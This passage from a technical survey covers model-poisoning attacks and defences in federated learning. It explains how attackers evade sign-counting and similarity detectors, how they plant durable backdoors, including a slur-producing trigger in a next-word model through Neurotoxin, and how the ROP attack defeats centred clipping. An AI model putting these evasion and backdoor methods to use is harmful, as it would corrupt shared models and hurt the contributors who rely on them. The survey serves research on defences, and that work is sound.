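| Trimmed mean | 2.1% | 5.7% | 88.7% | 8.4% | 20.8% | 53.9% |
| Norm clipping | 2.3% | 6.9% | 90.3% | 8.3% | 18.4% | 70.7% |
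| FLTrust | 3.4% | 12.6% | 88.7% | 21.5% | 65.2% | 67.3% |
| FLAME | 2.9% | 2.6% | 88.6% | 12.3% | 12.0% | 28.1% |
| FLCert | 3.3% | 4.6% | 88.1% | 18.3% | 29.0% | 43.6% |
| FLDetector | 4.7% | 95.2% | 90.0% | 16.7% | 100.0% | 99.4% |

The comparison favoured the older attacks, because Min-Max and four others had access to every genuine update and PoisonedFL had access to none. PoisonedFL still did more damage than any of the seven older attacks in 32 of the 40 cases with a defence. In six others, it and at least one older attack reduced the model to near-random guessing or worse. It clearly lost only on Purchase with the trimmed mean, where the Fang attack reached an error of 70 per cent.

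There is good evidence that accumulation caused the damage. In the runs that Xie and colleagues analysed, more than 90 per cent of parameters had moved in the attacker's chosen direction by the end of training, and the total displacement was much larger than under earlier attacks. A version of the attack with enormous updates did about as well against the median, the trimmed mean and norm clipping. The clipped updates kept their direction, so they continued to add up. The enormous updates did much worse against Multi-Krum and FLDetector, which can discard an update, and the attacker had to adjust the length of the updates to get past them.

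PoisonedFL also worked at lower attacker shares. On CIFAR-10, 60 fakes alongside the 1,200 genuine contributors were enough to break every defence in that test except Multi-Krum and FLAME. Making the contributors' data more alike did not help the defences against PoisonedFL, although it weakened the older attacks. Varying the share of contributors that the server selected in each round from 1 to 100 per cent made almost no difference. Even at 1 per cent, the server picked about 14 contributors per round, and more than nine rounds in ten included at least one fake.

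The attack's designers obtained these results with simulated contributors and fairly small networks. They also expect the attack to be harder to run among banks or hospitals, which usually verify one another before training together. If the server has any test data, its operator would easily notice an error rate of 90 per cent and abandon the model. That would satisfy an attacker who wants to stop the project, but it would not keep the attack secret.

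### Detectors designed for this attack

A fixed direction should itself be suspicious, so Xie and colleagues built two detectors to look for signs of it. Each gives every contributor a score, sorts the scores into two clusters and removes the contributors in the suspicious cluster. The server then trains a new model without them. If the clusters overlap too much, the detector removes nobody.

One detector counts how many signs change between a contributor's successive updates. Fake contributors running the original attack show no sign changes, and the detector found them accurately. In response, the attacker gave each sign a small chance of flipping in every round and shrank the flipped entries to nearly zero. When the chance of flipping was about 8 per cent, the detector found no fakes on CIFAR-10, and the attack still ruined the model.

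This defeats a detector that counts signs, but the fixed direction may still be detectable. The flipped entries are so small that they barely change the update's direction, so they would have little effect on a detector that gives large entries more weight, for example by measuring the angle between successive updates.

The other detector looks for contributors that send nearly identical updates. It adds up the distances from each contributor's update to its nearest neighbours over 20 rounds. Xie and colleagues even told the server how many fakes there were. The original fakes all sent the same update, so the distances between them were zero and the detector caught them. The attacker then added different random noise to the sizes of the values in each fake's update. Once the noise vector's magnitude was about 1.2 times that of the vector of sizes, detection failed and the model's error remained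 near 90 per cent.

Shrinking the model's total displacement to a preset length at the end of training lowered the error. The error still stayed high because most of the remaining movement was in the attacker's direction.

### Damage that stays hidden until a final step

An attacker can avoid a visible loss of accuracy while preparing the model for a single harmful update. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data*, studied models that keep training on new data while their accuracy is monitored. Their attack barely changes accuracy during a long preparation phase, then breaks the model with one update.

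Let $V(w)$ be the loss on held-out examples and $B(w)$ the loss on one particular batch of training data, the trigger batch. If the server takes a step of size $\eta$ to reduce $B$, the loss on the held-out examples changes to approximately

$$V(w-\eta\nabla B) \approx V(w) - \eta\,\nabla V(w)\cdot\nabla B(w)$$

In ordinary training, the two gradients usually point in similar directions, so their dot product is positive and learning from one batch also improves the model on other data. During the hidden phase, the attacker moves the model to parameters where this product is strongly negative. Learning from the trigger batch then makes the model much worse on everything else, even if every example in the batch is genuine and correctly labelled. To keep accuracy steady during the hidden phase, the attacker builds each malicious update from the normal training gradient plus a smaller push that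 lowers the product.

Pang and colleagues simulated federated learning on CIFAR-10. They first trained a network normally for 20,000 steps, to an accuracy of 83.38 per cent. After 1,000 steps of hidden poisoning, accuracy was still 82.09 per cent, but one step on a clean trigger batch then cut it to 27.66 per cent. A single poisoned step without the hidden phase cut accuracy only to 72.07 per cent under the same limit on gradient length.

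The damage grew with the length of the hidden phase. In another series of tests, accuracy after a clean trigger batch was 63 per cent with 200 hidden steps and 42 per cent with 500. Tighter clipping reduced the damage. When Pang and colleagues lowered the limit from 10 to 1, accuracy after the trigger was about 70 per cent, and with a limit of 0.1 it was 81 per cent. However, clipping also slowed normal training.

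Unlike a backdoor, this attack is triggered by a training step rather than an input to the finished model, and it reduces accuracy on all inputs. A monitor that measures accuracy after every step would detect the collapse only after it happened. Restoring the previous version would bring accuracy back, but that version would still contain the weakness.

For this to work, the attacker has to know the trigger batch in advance or supply it. If it controls only some contributors, it also has to cancel the effect of the honest updates in each round, so it must know those updates before sending its own. Pang and colleagues used this kind of correction in their federated tests, so the fall to 27.66 per cent does not show what a small group of malicious contributors could do.

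The attack was much weaker when the attacker could make only small changes to training images. The final step then caused a drop of 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the version. When the attacker could alter just 10 per cent of the images in each batch, the drop was 2 to 6 points.

### Steering towards a chosen accuracy

Some attackers may prefer to cause a small, permanent loss of accuracy rather than a collapse. A company could, for instance, make a competitor's model slightly worse than its own without giving the competitor any reason to investigate. The competitor would not know how accurate its model would have been without the attack, so it might blame its data or training settings.

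Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Denial-of-Service or Fine-Grained Control*, designed the Flexible Model Poisoning Attack (FMPA) for this purpose. The attacker first predicts the next shared model from earlier ones. It keeps a running average $s_t$ of past models in which recent ones count more, and a second running average $s'_t$ that smooths $s_t$ in the same way. The gap between them shows where the model is heading:

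$$\hat{w}_{t+1} = s_t + \frac{s_t-s'_t}{1-\alpha}$$

Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the latest model gets in the running average. The attacker then trains the predicted model to perform worse, changing it as little as possible, until its accuracy on the attacker's own test data falls to the chosen level. This gives a target model $\tilde{w}$. Suppose $m$ of $n$ contributors are malicious and the server takes a plain average. To move the shared model to the target, each of them sends

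$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \bar{\Delta} + \frac{n}{m}\,(\tilde{w}-\hat{w}_{t+1})$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average update they would have sent if they had been honest. The factor $n/m$ makes up for the averaging, and with 20 per cent of contributors malicious it is five. If the attacker does not know the right factor, it raises it gradually and checks the effect on its own test data. Once the shared model is near the target, the attacker has only to cancel what honest contributors would undo in the next round.

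The attackers aimed to reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 2.5, 5 or 10 points under nine aggregation rules. In 22 of the 27 cases, the actual reduction was within one point of the target. The largest miss was 3.3 points, under DnC.

Random selection of contributors weakened this attack and the others in the same comparison, because the attacker could not influence the model consistently. Xie and colleagues found almost no such effect. An attack that holds a model at a set accuracy must correct it whenever honest contributors pull it away, while PoisonedFL can miss a round and continue later. This difference cannot fully explain the disagreement, because selection did not affect the older attacks that Xie and colleagues tested either. The number of contributors probably also matters, since a random sample from a small group is more likely to include no malicious contributors.

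Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning*, borrowed a method from control engineering to approach the target at a chosen speed. Their attack, FedSA, treats the whole training process as a machine to steer. The attacker starts with a target model, which it can get by stopping an ordinary training run early. It then measures the error $e = \tilde{w}-w$ between the target and the shared model and adjusts its updates so that the error follows

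$$\frac{de}{dt} = -ke - C$$

The error then settles at $-C/k$. This equation has the same form as the one-parameter model at the start of this section, with $k$ in place of the curvature and $C$ in place of the bias, but here the attacker chooses both $k$ and $C$. A larger $k$ makes the model approach the target faster, and changing $C$ moves the resting point without requiring a new target model.

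Pan and colleagues prove that the error converges, but only for aggregation rules that respond smoothly to malicious updates. Krum does not respond smoothly, because a small change in one update can make it select a different update. If a rule rejects all the malicious updates, the attacker cannot use them to steer the model. An attacker who does not know the rule has to use earlier rounds to estimate how it responds.

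In the experiments, 5 of 50 contributors were malicious. Under plain averaging on CIFAR-10, with a target accuracy of 60 per cent, FedSA reached 59.8 and FMPA 53.2. With a target of 50 per cent, FedSA reached 50.9 and FMPA 57.7. FMPA was much less precise than in its own paper, where the share of malicious contributors was twice as large. The test was not independent, because Leo Yu Zhang worked on both attacks.

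FedSA was also less precise under some robust rules. On MNIST with the coordinate-wise median, the target was 80 per cent accuracy but the result was 69.7, a loss of about 28 points instead of the intended 18. An operator who expected accuracy well above 90 per cent on such an easy task would probably notice either loss. A loss of two or three points on a new task, where nobody knows what accuracy to expect, would be much harder to recognise as an attack.

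## What sustained poisoning does to the trained model

Poisoning can make a model less accurate on everything, make it fail on chosen classes, or plant a backdoor that leaves ordinary accuracy intact. A large general loss is easy to notice. PoisonedFL, for example, often reduced models to little better than guessing. Failure on one chosen class is harder to notice when that class is rarer. If a model gets one of ten equally common classes entirely wrong, its overall accuracy falls by about ten points. With 100 classes it falls by about one point, and an operator may notice only by checking each class separately.

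Errors on rare inputs are even harder to find. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) tested attacks on both ordinary and rare inputs. In one attack on CIFAR-10, the attacker relabelled 512 pictures from one class as another. In a second, it labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Ordinary test sets contain few such planes, so the error barely affects test results, and honest contributors have few pictures that would correct it.

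### Why backdoors fade

Honest contributors' updates gradually erase a backdoor, even though the contributors don't know the trigger and never train against it. The backdoor depends on particular parameter values, and the ordinary task uses many of the same parameters. If the attacker has raised a parameter above the value that best fits the honest data, later updates lower it again. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned earlier when it trains on something else.

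The one-parameter model from the previous section gives an idea of the speed. If the attacker leaves when the offset is $D$, the offset $t$ rounds later is

$$D\,(1-\eta\mu)^t$$

With a step size of 0.1, the offset halves in 69 rounds when the curvature $\mu$ is 0.1, and in about 6,900 rounds when it is 0.001. In a flat direction it never shrinks. A backdoor therefore lasts longest if the attacker places it in parameters that honest training does not change.

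Neurotoxin does this with one extra line of code. Most of the length of an ordinary gradient comes from a small number of parameters. The attacker looks at the last combined gradient, $g_{\text{prev}}$, finds the $k$ per cent of parameters with the largest values, and leaves those out of its own update:

$$g'_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } j \in \text{top}_k(g_{\text{prev}})\\ g_j & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

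In the main experiment, 8,000 simulated devices trained a model to predict the next word in Reddit comments, with ten selected per round. One device was malicious in each attacked round, and the server clipped updates as tightly as it could without slowing normal training. The backdoor made the model complete phrases about people of certain nationalities or skin colours with an insult. Zhang and colleagues measured the backdoor's lifespan, the number of rounds it kept working more than half the time after the attacker left. In one test, an ordinary backdoor lasted 11 rounds and a Neurotoxin backdoor lasted 67.

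Short triggers made of common words are the hardest to preserve, because honest contributors keep updating the parameters for those words. Neurotoxin helped most with these triggers. These are the lifespans after 80 attacked rounds.

| Length of trigger | Ordinary backdoor | Neurotoxin |
|---|---:|---:|
| Three words | 78 rounds | 123 rounds |
| Two words | 54 rounds | 93 rounds |
| One word | 32 rounds | 122 rounds |

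The best value of $k$ was small, because an attacker that avoids too many parameters can no longer learn the backdoor well. Weak random noise added by the server cut the lifespan from 70 rounds to 41 for Neurotoxin, but only from 17 to 13 for the ordinary backdoor. A likely reason is that honest updates already disturb the parameters an ordinary backdoor uses, but normally make little change to those Neurotoxin uses.

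### Teaching the backdoor more thoroughly

Liu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Beyond Traditional Threats* (2024), made backdoors last longer by varying the trigger. In an earlier attack called DBA, the attacker divides a trigger into, say, four blocks of pixels and gives each block to a different malicious contributor. Their own attack, FCBA, uses every combination of one, two or three blocks. With $m$ blocks, this requires

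$$2^m-2$$

malicious contributors, or 14 for four blocks. The finished model responds to the complete trigger, which none of them used in training.

The experiments had 100 contributors with uneven data. On MNIST, FCBA still worked 99.5 per cent of the time 120 rounds after the attack, compared with 64.6 per cent for DBA. The figures were 79.5 and 70.7 per cent on CIFAR-10, and 57.8 and 0.95 per cent on a set of traffic signs.

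Each malicious contributor in this attack sent a single update, multiplied by as much as 100 so that averaging would not dilute it too much, so the poisoning was not gradual. Ordinary accuracy dipped while the attack was under way. Liu and colleagues conclude that existing defences work poorly against FCBA, yet in their tests a tighter limit on update size weakened the backdoor and barely affected ordinary accuracy. A patient attacker could use the same combinations of blocks in small updates, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would then last as long.

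### Can honest training absorb a backdoor?

If backdoors fade by themselves, an operator might rely on honest contributors to remove them. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, calculated when that works. In their setting, a model's owner picks one trainer for each training step. The trainer is malicious with probability $p$ and honest with probability $q = 1-p$. Planting a backdoor takes $\tau$ malicious steps, and the backdoor then survives up to $\pi$ honest steps in a row.

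In the best case for the attacker, honest steps do not undo a partly planted backdoor, and one malicious step fully renews a fading one. The formula for how often the backdoor works in the long run then simplifies to

$$1-q^{\pi+1}$$

This is the probability that at least one of the last $\pi+1$ steps was malicious. The table gives it for lifespans of 11 and 67 rounds, from the Reddit test, and 27 steps, which Seddik and colleagues estimated for their own experiment.

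| Chance that the attacker takes part in a given step | Lifespan 11 | Lifespan 27 | Lifespan 67 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 1% | 11% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 72% | 95% | nearly 100% |

These are upper limits, because a single contribution would probably not restore the backdoor completely. In the Reddit tests, the ordinary backdoor needed 40 attacked rounds to reach full success. But the limits show that durability matters even to an attacker who never leaves, because a longer-lasting backdoor keeps working between the rounds in which the server picks one of the attacker's contributors.

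In the worst case for the attacker, a single honest step wipes out a partly planted backdoor, so the attacker needs $\tau$ malicious steps in a row. In the experiment $\tau$ was about 2, which is too small to make this a strong defence. With that value and 10 per cent of trainers malicious, by the formulas, the backdoor would be functional between 64 and 95 per cent of the time.

Seddik and colleagues tested a much larger share of malicious trainers, half of the 100 who trained a network on CIFAR-10. The malicious trainers put a small patch on 30 per cent of the pictures in each batch they poisoned. After 10,000 steps with no other defence, the backdoor worked 99.5 per cent of the time. The owner then audited a random 10 per cent of steps, using a simulated check that caught 90 per cent of malicious ones. Each time the owner caught a trainer, it cut that trainer's chance of selection by a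 fifth relative to the others. The backdoor's success rate fell to 7.2 per cent, ordinary accuracy stayed at about 80 per cent, and the audits added less than 3 per cent to the running time.

Most of this protection came from the audits, because honest training alone had almost no effect at that share. The audits work only if the owner can check a training step, including its data, which federated learning normally prevents. The method also assumes that the attacker doesn't know when training will end. An attacker who knew could wait and poison the final steps, leaving honest trainers no time to remove the backdoor.

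### How few contributors it takes and whom they harm

Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*, designed an attack that accumulates towards a fixed destination. In this attack, CollaPois, the attacker first trains a complete model $X$ that contains a backdoor. Whenever the server selects one of its contributors, that contributor sends

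$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \psi\,(X-w_t)$$

where $\psi$ is a random number, between 0.9 and 1 in the main experiments, that makes the updates less alike. Honest contributors with different data pull in different directions and partly cancel out, while every malicious update pulls towards $X$.

Lai and colleagues derive a minimum attacker share from this idea. They assume that all updates are equally long and that honest ones lean against the attacker, each at an angle $\beta$ from the exactly opposite direction. If $\beta$ has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ in radians, and $\psi$ lies between $a$ and $b$, the minimum is

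$$\frac{2-s^2-m^2}{a+b+2-s^2-m^2}$$

This share falls as honest updates become more scattered. But the proof replaces $\cos\beta$ with $1-\beta^2/2$, which is accurate only for small angles. With every honest update at 80 degrees, the formula gives a minimum of 2.6 per cent, while the exact cosine gives 15.5 per cent. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula that a small share can be enough.

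The experiments used 5,600 simulated contributors for Sentiment140, which sorts tweets into positive and negative, and 3,400 for FEMNIST, which contains handwritten characters. With 0.5 per cent of contributors compromised, the backdoor worked more than 70 per cent of the time for 15 per cent of honest contributors, even with robust training. Limiting the size of updates and adding noise often left the model exposed. Krum and a rule that adjusts the learning rate blocked more of the attack, but reduced ordinary accuracy by an average of 25 and 62 per cent respectively.

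The attack harmed contributors unevenly, which an average over all of them would hide. On FEMNIST, its success rate on each contributor's own test data varied widely and was highest for those whose mix of labels resembled the attacker's.

| Honest contributors, from most to least affected | Backdoor success | Similarity to the attacker's label mix |
|---|---:|---:|
| Top 1% | 98.5% | 0.95 |
| Next 24% | 67.1% | 0.91 |
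| Next 25% | 58.2% | 0.90 |
| Remaining 50% | 31.6% | 0.85 |

The weighted average is about 47 per cent. This understates the harm to a hospital in the worst-affected group, especially if the attacker chose data that resembles that hospital's patients.

Some of these rates overstate the damage. The published definition counts every test example that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class when the trigger is present, including examples that truly belong to that class. On a balanced two-class task such as Sentiment140, a perfectly accurate model with no backdoor would score about 50 per cent. The inflation is smaller on average for FEMNIST, which has many classes, but a contributor with mostly target-class data could still appear badly infected.

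Heterogeneity also mattered less than the theory suggests. The average success rate was 83.3 per cent with the most uneven data and 79.9 per cent with the most even. The experiment varied only the mix of labels. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) notes that FEMNIST's writers also differ in handwriting and in how much they wrote, and that Sentiment140's users write short, noisy texts in a changing vocabulary. Heterogeneity may have a stronger effect when data differ in these ways, but these results do not establish that.

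### Is this a practical risk?

*Back to the Drawing Board*, by researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, argues that attacks like these are unrealistic in large production systems. To control a quarter of the devices running a keyboard app with a billion installations, an attacker would need 250 million phones. The paper puts the practical maximum at 0.1 per cent of devices for an attacker who can only poison data, and at 0.01 per cent for one who breaks into devices and writes updates directly. Even 0.01 per cent of that app's devices would be 100,000 phones. At the paper's price of about 25 dollars each, the phones alone would cost 2.5 million dollars, and the attacker would also have to keep the malicious software working and avoid detection.

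With these shares and plain averaging, the paper's strongest attacks had the following effect on accuracy.

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% | Direct updates, 0.01% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Robust rules did much better, with accuracy usually falling by less than one point even when 1 per cent of devices were malicious. A simple limit on update size protected the model as well as more complicated rules did. Limiting how much data each device could use also worked well against poisoned data. For banks and hospitals, the paper reports that poisoned data had no effect and argues that contracts and professionally maintained software make direct attacks unlikely.

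The paper calls plain averaging highly robust, which is hard to reconcile with the last column of its table, where one device in 10,000 causes a large loss of nine or ten points. Plain averaging was also the only rule the paper identified in production systems, and Chen and colleagues found it still dominant on commercial platforms in 2026. The results support adding a size limit, but they don't show that systems without one are safe.

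The paper also tests only attacks on general accuracy. Zhang and colleagues make this objection and report a backdoor that lasted 154 rounds after the attacker supplied 150 of 300,000 updates, despite clipping. However, they had one malicious device take part in each attacked round, whereas real selection would spread those devices out at random. CollaPois is less of a challenge to the paper than it looks, because its malicious contributors write their updates directly and the smallest share it tests, 0.1 per cent, is ten times the limit that *Back to the Drawing Board* considers practical for such attackers.

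Another objection is that an attacker can create false identities instead of breaking into phones, and at the prices in *Fake or Compromised?*, each one costs about a dollar. *Back to the Drawing Board* assumes that the operator already blocks such identities, and says that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix its device checks before using federated learning. This is sensible advice, but it makes the defence depend on controlling who joins rather than on how updates are combined, and many open systems have no comparable checks.

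The cost of an attack also depends on the size of the system. At a dollar per identity, a 5 per cent share of a billion-device system would cost more than 50 million dollars, not counting the cost of evading checks. There is therefore a strong case that the risk to general accuracy is low in a huge system that verifies devices and clips updates, but the case for low risk is weak in small projects with open registration, where a few hundred dollars can buy a substantial share. Neither side has shown how often such attacks happen, since both rely on simulations and assumed prices.

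### Recovering after detection

The quickest response is to remove the attackers and restore an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. This works well after a sudden attack, when the operator can see which version was the last good one. Gradual poisoning causes no abrupt change to mark that version. In the one-parameter model with curvature 0.01 and the earlier bias of 0.0816, the offset reaches 5.2 after 1,000 rounds. Going back 100 rounds removes only about 6 per cent of it, while going back to the start removes all of it but also discards the progress honest contributors made over those 1,000 rounds. If the operator doesn't know when the attack began, it has to guess how far back to go, and checkpoints that old may no longer exist.

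Another option is to exclude the attackers and keep training. According to Zhang and colleagues, a few more passes of training erase ordinary backdoors, but their own backdoor still worked occasionally after 170 honest rounds. Drift in a flat direction may never disappear. The operator also can't easily tell when to stop, because it can't measure the success of a backdoor whose trigger it doesn't know.

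Retraining from scratch without the attackers removes their influence completely, provided the operator has identified them all. This may be acceptable for a phone model that takes one to ten days to train. But it requires as much computation from the honest contributors as the original run did, and some of them may have left or deleted their data.

FedRecover, a method that Cao, Jia and colleagues proposed in 2022, reduces the work for contributors. During the original run, the server stores every shared model $w_t$ and every contributor's update $g_i^t$. After identifying the attackers, it replays the run without them and estimates what each remaining contributor would have sent:

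$$\hat{g}_i^t = g_i^t + H_i^t\,(\hat{w}_t-w_t)$$

Here $\hat{w}_t$ is the recovered model and $H_i^t$ is an estimate of how the contributor's gradient changes as the model's parameters change. Contributors compute real updates only in the first and last rounds, at intervals in between, and when an estimate looks abnormal.

A long attack makes this harder. If the poisoned model drifted further, the gap $\hat{w}_t-w_t$ is larger and a straight-line estimate is likely to be less reliable. The server must also have kept its records since before the attack began. With 100 contributors per round, 1,000 rounds and a million parameters stored in four bytes each, the updates alone take up 400 gigabytes. The basic method can't be used with secure aggregation, because the server never sees individual updates. If the server overlooks a malicious contributor, the replay includes that contributor's poisoned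 updates.

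## Defences that use a contributor's past updates

A server that follows the same contributor over many rounds can notice a bias too small to see in any one of them. Suppose a contributor's value for one parameter differs from the honest average by a steady bias $b$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Over $T$ rounds the bias adds up to $Tb$. The noise adds up to only about $\sigma\sqrt{T}$, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. The bias therefore stands out by $k$ standard errors once

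$$Tb \ge k\sigma\sqrt{T}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad T \ge \left(\frac{k\sigma}{b}\right)^2$$

With 12 malicious contributors out of 50, the attack from *A Little Is Enough* uses a bias of $0.34\sigma$. At $k=4$, the server needs about 140 rounds to detect the attack. If the server selects each contributor in only one of every ten rounds, detection takes about 1,400 rounds, and some projects finish before then.

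An honest contributor exceeds four standard errors in about one check out of 16,000, so a server that checked a million parameters separately would raise about 63 false alarms for every honest contributor. Adding up each contributor's whole updates and measuring the length of the total works better. If parameters vary independently, a malicious update at $0.34\sigma$ starts out closer to the honest mean than a typical honest one. After nine rounds, the malicious contributor's accumulated deviation is as long as an honest contributor's, and after 140 rounds it is four times as long.

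The number of parameters does not weaken this test. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning*, a 2024 paper on malicious contributors that change over time, uses a standard bound for random errors that average zero and never exceed a length $M$. With probability at least $1-p$, their sum is no longer than

$$M\sqrt{2T\ln(2/p)}$$

For 10,000 rounds and $p = 0.01$, this is about $326M$, while errors that all point the same way can add up to $10{,}000M$.

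An attacker can respond by reducing the bias in its updates. To stay below four standard errors for 10,000 rounds, it must keep the bias under $0.04\sigma$, and its updates then add up to $400\sigma$ instead of $3{,}400\sigma$. Using past updates does not stop the drift, but the total drift that can go undetected now grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

### Momentum and centred clipping

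The simplest form of memory leaves the record with the contributors. Each honest contributor sends a running average of its gradients, called momentum:

$$m_{i,t} = (1-\beta)\,g_{i,t} + \beta\,m_{i,t-1}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives older gradients more weight. If the noise is independent from round to round, its standard deviation falls to

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}}$$

This is about $0.23\sigma$ with $\beta = 0.9$ and about $0.07\sigma$ with $\beta = 0.99$. A steady bias stays the same size, so it becomes easier to detect.

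A malicious contributor can skip the averaging, so momentum protects the model mainly by making honest updates differ much less, which leaves the attacker less room to hide. With $z = 0.34$, the largest shift the attacker can hide falls from $0.34\sigma$ to $0.078\sigma$ or $0.024\sigma$. In the one-parameter model with a curvature of 0.1 and the coordinate-wise median, the final offset falls from 3.4 to 0.78 or 0.24.

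In their 2021 paper, Karimireddy and colleagues combined momentum with a new aggregation rule, centred clipping. The server starts from the previous round's result $v$ and limits how far each contributor can pull it away:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i-v)\min\left(1,\frac{\tau}{\|m_i-v\|}\right)$$

In the earlier example of six honest updates and one of −13, if the previous result was 0.8 and $\tau = 1$, the rule treats −13 as −0.2 and the honest 2.2 as 1.8, and it returns 0.77. One attacker among seven can move the result by at most $\tau/7$ in a round, however extreme its update. The rule also keeps part of every honest outlier, so it avoided the 75 per cent ceiling that the medians and Krum hit in the earlier test, where some digits were more common than others.

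Karimireddy and colleagues prove that momentum with any rule that meets their definition of robustness brings the average squared gradient down to roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)}$$

where $\delta$ is the attacker share. Unlike the permanent error of memoryless rules, this shrinks towards zero as training continues. With 50 contributors, a 10 per cent attacker share raises the bracket from 0.02 to 0.12, so training needs about six times as many rounds to reach the same bound. The proof requires honest contributors to draw from the same data and the malicious ones to remain the same throughout.

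The guarantee for centred clipping covers attacker shares $\delta$ of up to 10 per cent and is very loose. Even after many clipping steps, it allows a squared error of $4000\,\delta\rho^2$, where $\rho^2$ is an upper bound on the expected squared distance between two honest updates. At $\delta = 0.1$, the result could be $20\rho$ from the honest average. Karimireddy and colleagues say they did not try to optimise these constants.

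The experiments included a larger share of malicious contributors than the guarantee covers. Of the 25 contributors training on CIFAR-10, five were malicious in most tests and 11 in the test of inner-product manipulation. Momentum generally improved every rule. Centred clipping did best in almost all the tests, and against *A Little Is Enough* and inner-product manipulation it nearly matched the accuracy of training without attackers.

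The defence's results were weaker in the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. With one training step per round, it averaged 73.2 per cent accuracy on balanced MNIST data and 46.8 per cent on uneven data, compared with 71.2 and 47.0 per cent for plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, it was three to five points better than plain averaging. The benchmark's formula allows either momentum or ordinary gradients, so a lack of momentum could partly explain the weaker results.

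### An attack on the clipping centre

Centred clipping uses the last combined momentum as its reference point, which every contributor can calculate by dividing the difference between two successive models by the learning rate. Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022) built an attack that uses this in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*.

Older attacks start from the current honest average, which usually lies some distance from the previous result. Part of their permitted distance $\tau$ therefore goes towards matching honest contributors, and clipping shrinks the harmful part as well. The new attack, relocated orthogonal perturbation (ROP), starts from the clipping centre itself, so it can spend the whole of $\tau$ on the harmful part. In its main version, every malicious contributor sends

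$$m_{\text{mal}} = \tilde{m}_{t-1} + z\,\frac{p_\perp}{\|p_\perp\|}$$

where $\tilde{m}_{t-1}$ is the previous result. To obtain $p_\perp$, the attacker takes a list of ones and removes the part that points along a mixture of the previous result and the current honest average. What remains is at right angles to the direction of training. Clipping considers only the length of a deviation, so a sideways push of length $\tau$ passes unchanged.

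Momentum even helps this attack, because the combined momentum changes slowly, so the sideways direction does too and the pushes accumulate. The poisoned result then becomes the next round's clipping centre. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $\tau = 1$, the average cosine between a malicious update and the centre was 0.44, compared with 0.07 for honest momentum. A server that also tested direction would therefore reject honest contributors first.

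Özfatura and colleagues also tested whether the damage depends on perturbations accumulating across rounds. In the attack from *A Little Is Enough*, the cosine between successive perturbations was 0.94 without momentum and 0.999 with $\beta = 0.99$. When they reversed the perturbation's sign in every other round, the model trained normally under the trimmed mean. The perturbations were as large as before, so the damage must have come from their constant direction.

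In tests with evenly distributed data and five malicious contributors out of 25, ROP cut accuracy under centred clipping by nearly 35 per cent on CIFAR-10 and by 40 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes. Both results used $\beta = 0.99$, the setting that had looked safest. On the easier Fashion-MNIST, accuracy fell by 5 to 7 per cent. The attacker knew all the honest contributors' data and gradients, but it needs the honest average only for a small part of the calculation.

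Even without an attacker, centred clipping with $\tau = 0.1$ and momentum did not converge when contributors had uneven CIFAR-10 data, although models trained normally under other rules.

Özfatura and colleagues split each round into steps to make the centre harder to predict. The server sorts contributors by their similarity to the previous result and forms groups that mix similar and dissimilar ones. It clips the average of one group, updates the centre, and moves to the next. With $\beta = 0.9$, CIFAR-10 accuracy stayed close to normal under ROP and the other attacks they tried. But they had designed ROP for a fixed centre, so this result is only weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an attacker that plans for a moving one. They also note that several attackers can end up in the same group and partly combine their effect.

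### Adding up each contributor's deviations

A server can also keep the records itself and remove contributors whose totals drift away from the rest. Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, designed such a test for convex losses, which are bowl-shaped and have no separate valleys. Let $e_t$ be the error in a contributor's gradient in round $t$, $x_t$ the model, $x_1$ the starting model and $x^*$ the best one. The contributor's total effect on training depends on a sum that splits into two parts:

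$$\sum_t e_t\cdot(x_t-x^*) = \sum_t e_t\cdot(x_t-x_1) + \Big(\sum_t e_t\Big)\cdot(x_1-x^*)$$

The server keeps two totals for each contributor. $B_i$ is the sum of its gradients, which reveals a steady bias. $A_i$ is the sum of each gradient's dot product with the model's displacement from the start. It reveals an attacker that reverses its errors so that they cancel in $B_i$ but times them to do harm. The server compares each total with a median and permanently removes any contributor that is too far from it. In each round, it also rejects any gradient that is far from the others.

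If an honest gradient's random error never exceeds a length $V$, the limit for $B_i$ is

$$4V\sqrt{T\ln(16nT/p)}$$

where $p$ is the accepted chance of failure. With 50 contributors, 10,000 rounds and $p = 0.01$, the limit is about $1{,}810V$. An attacker with a steady bias of $0.34V$ would reach it after about 5,300 rounds, more than halfway through training.

The guarantee does not rely on catching every attacker, because those who stay within the limits can do only limited harm. To bring the loss within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum, the method needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to

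$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2n}+\frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small and 24 per cent of 50 contributors are attackers, training needs about four times as many rounds as it would without attackers. Alistarh and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the last term. In this setting, a gradual attack can slow training but cannot keep the model from its best value forever.

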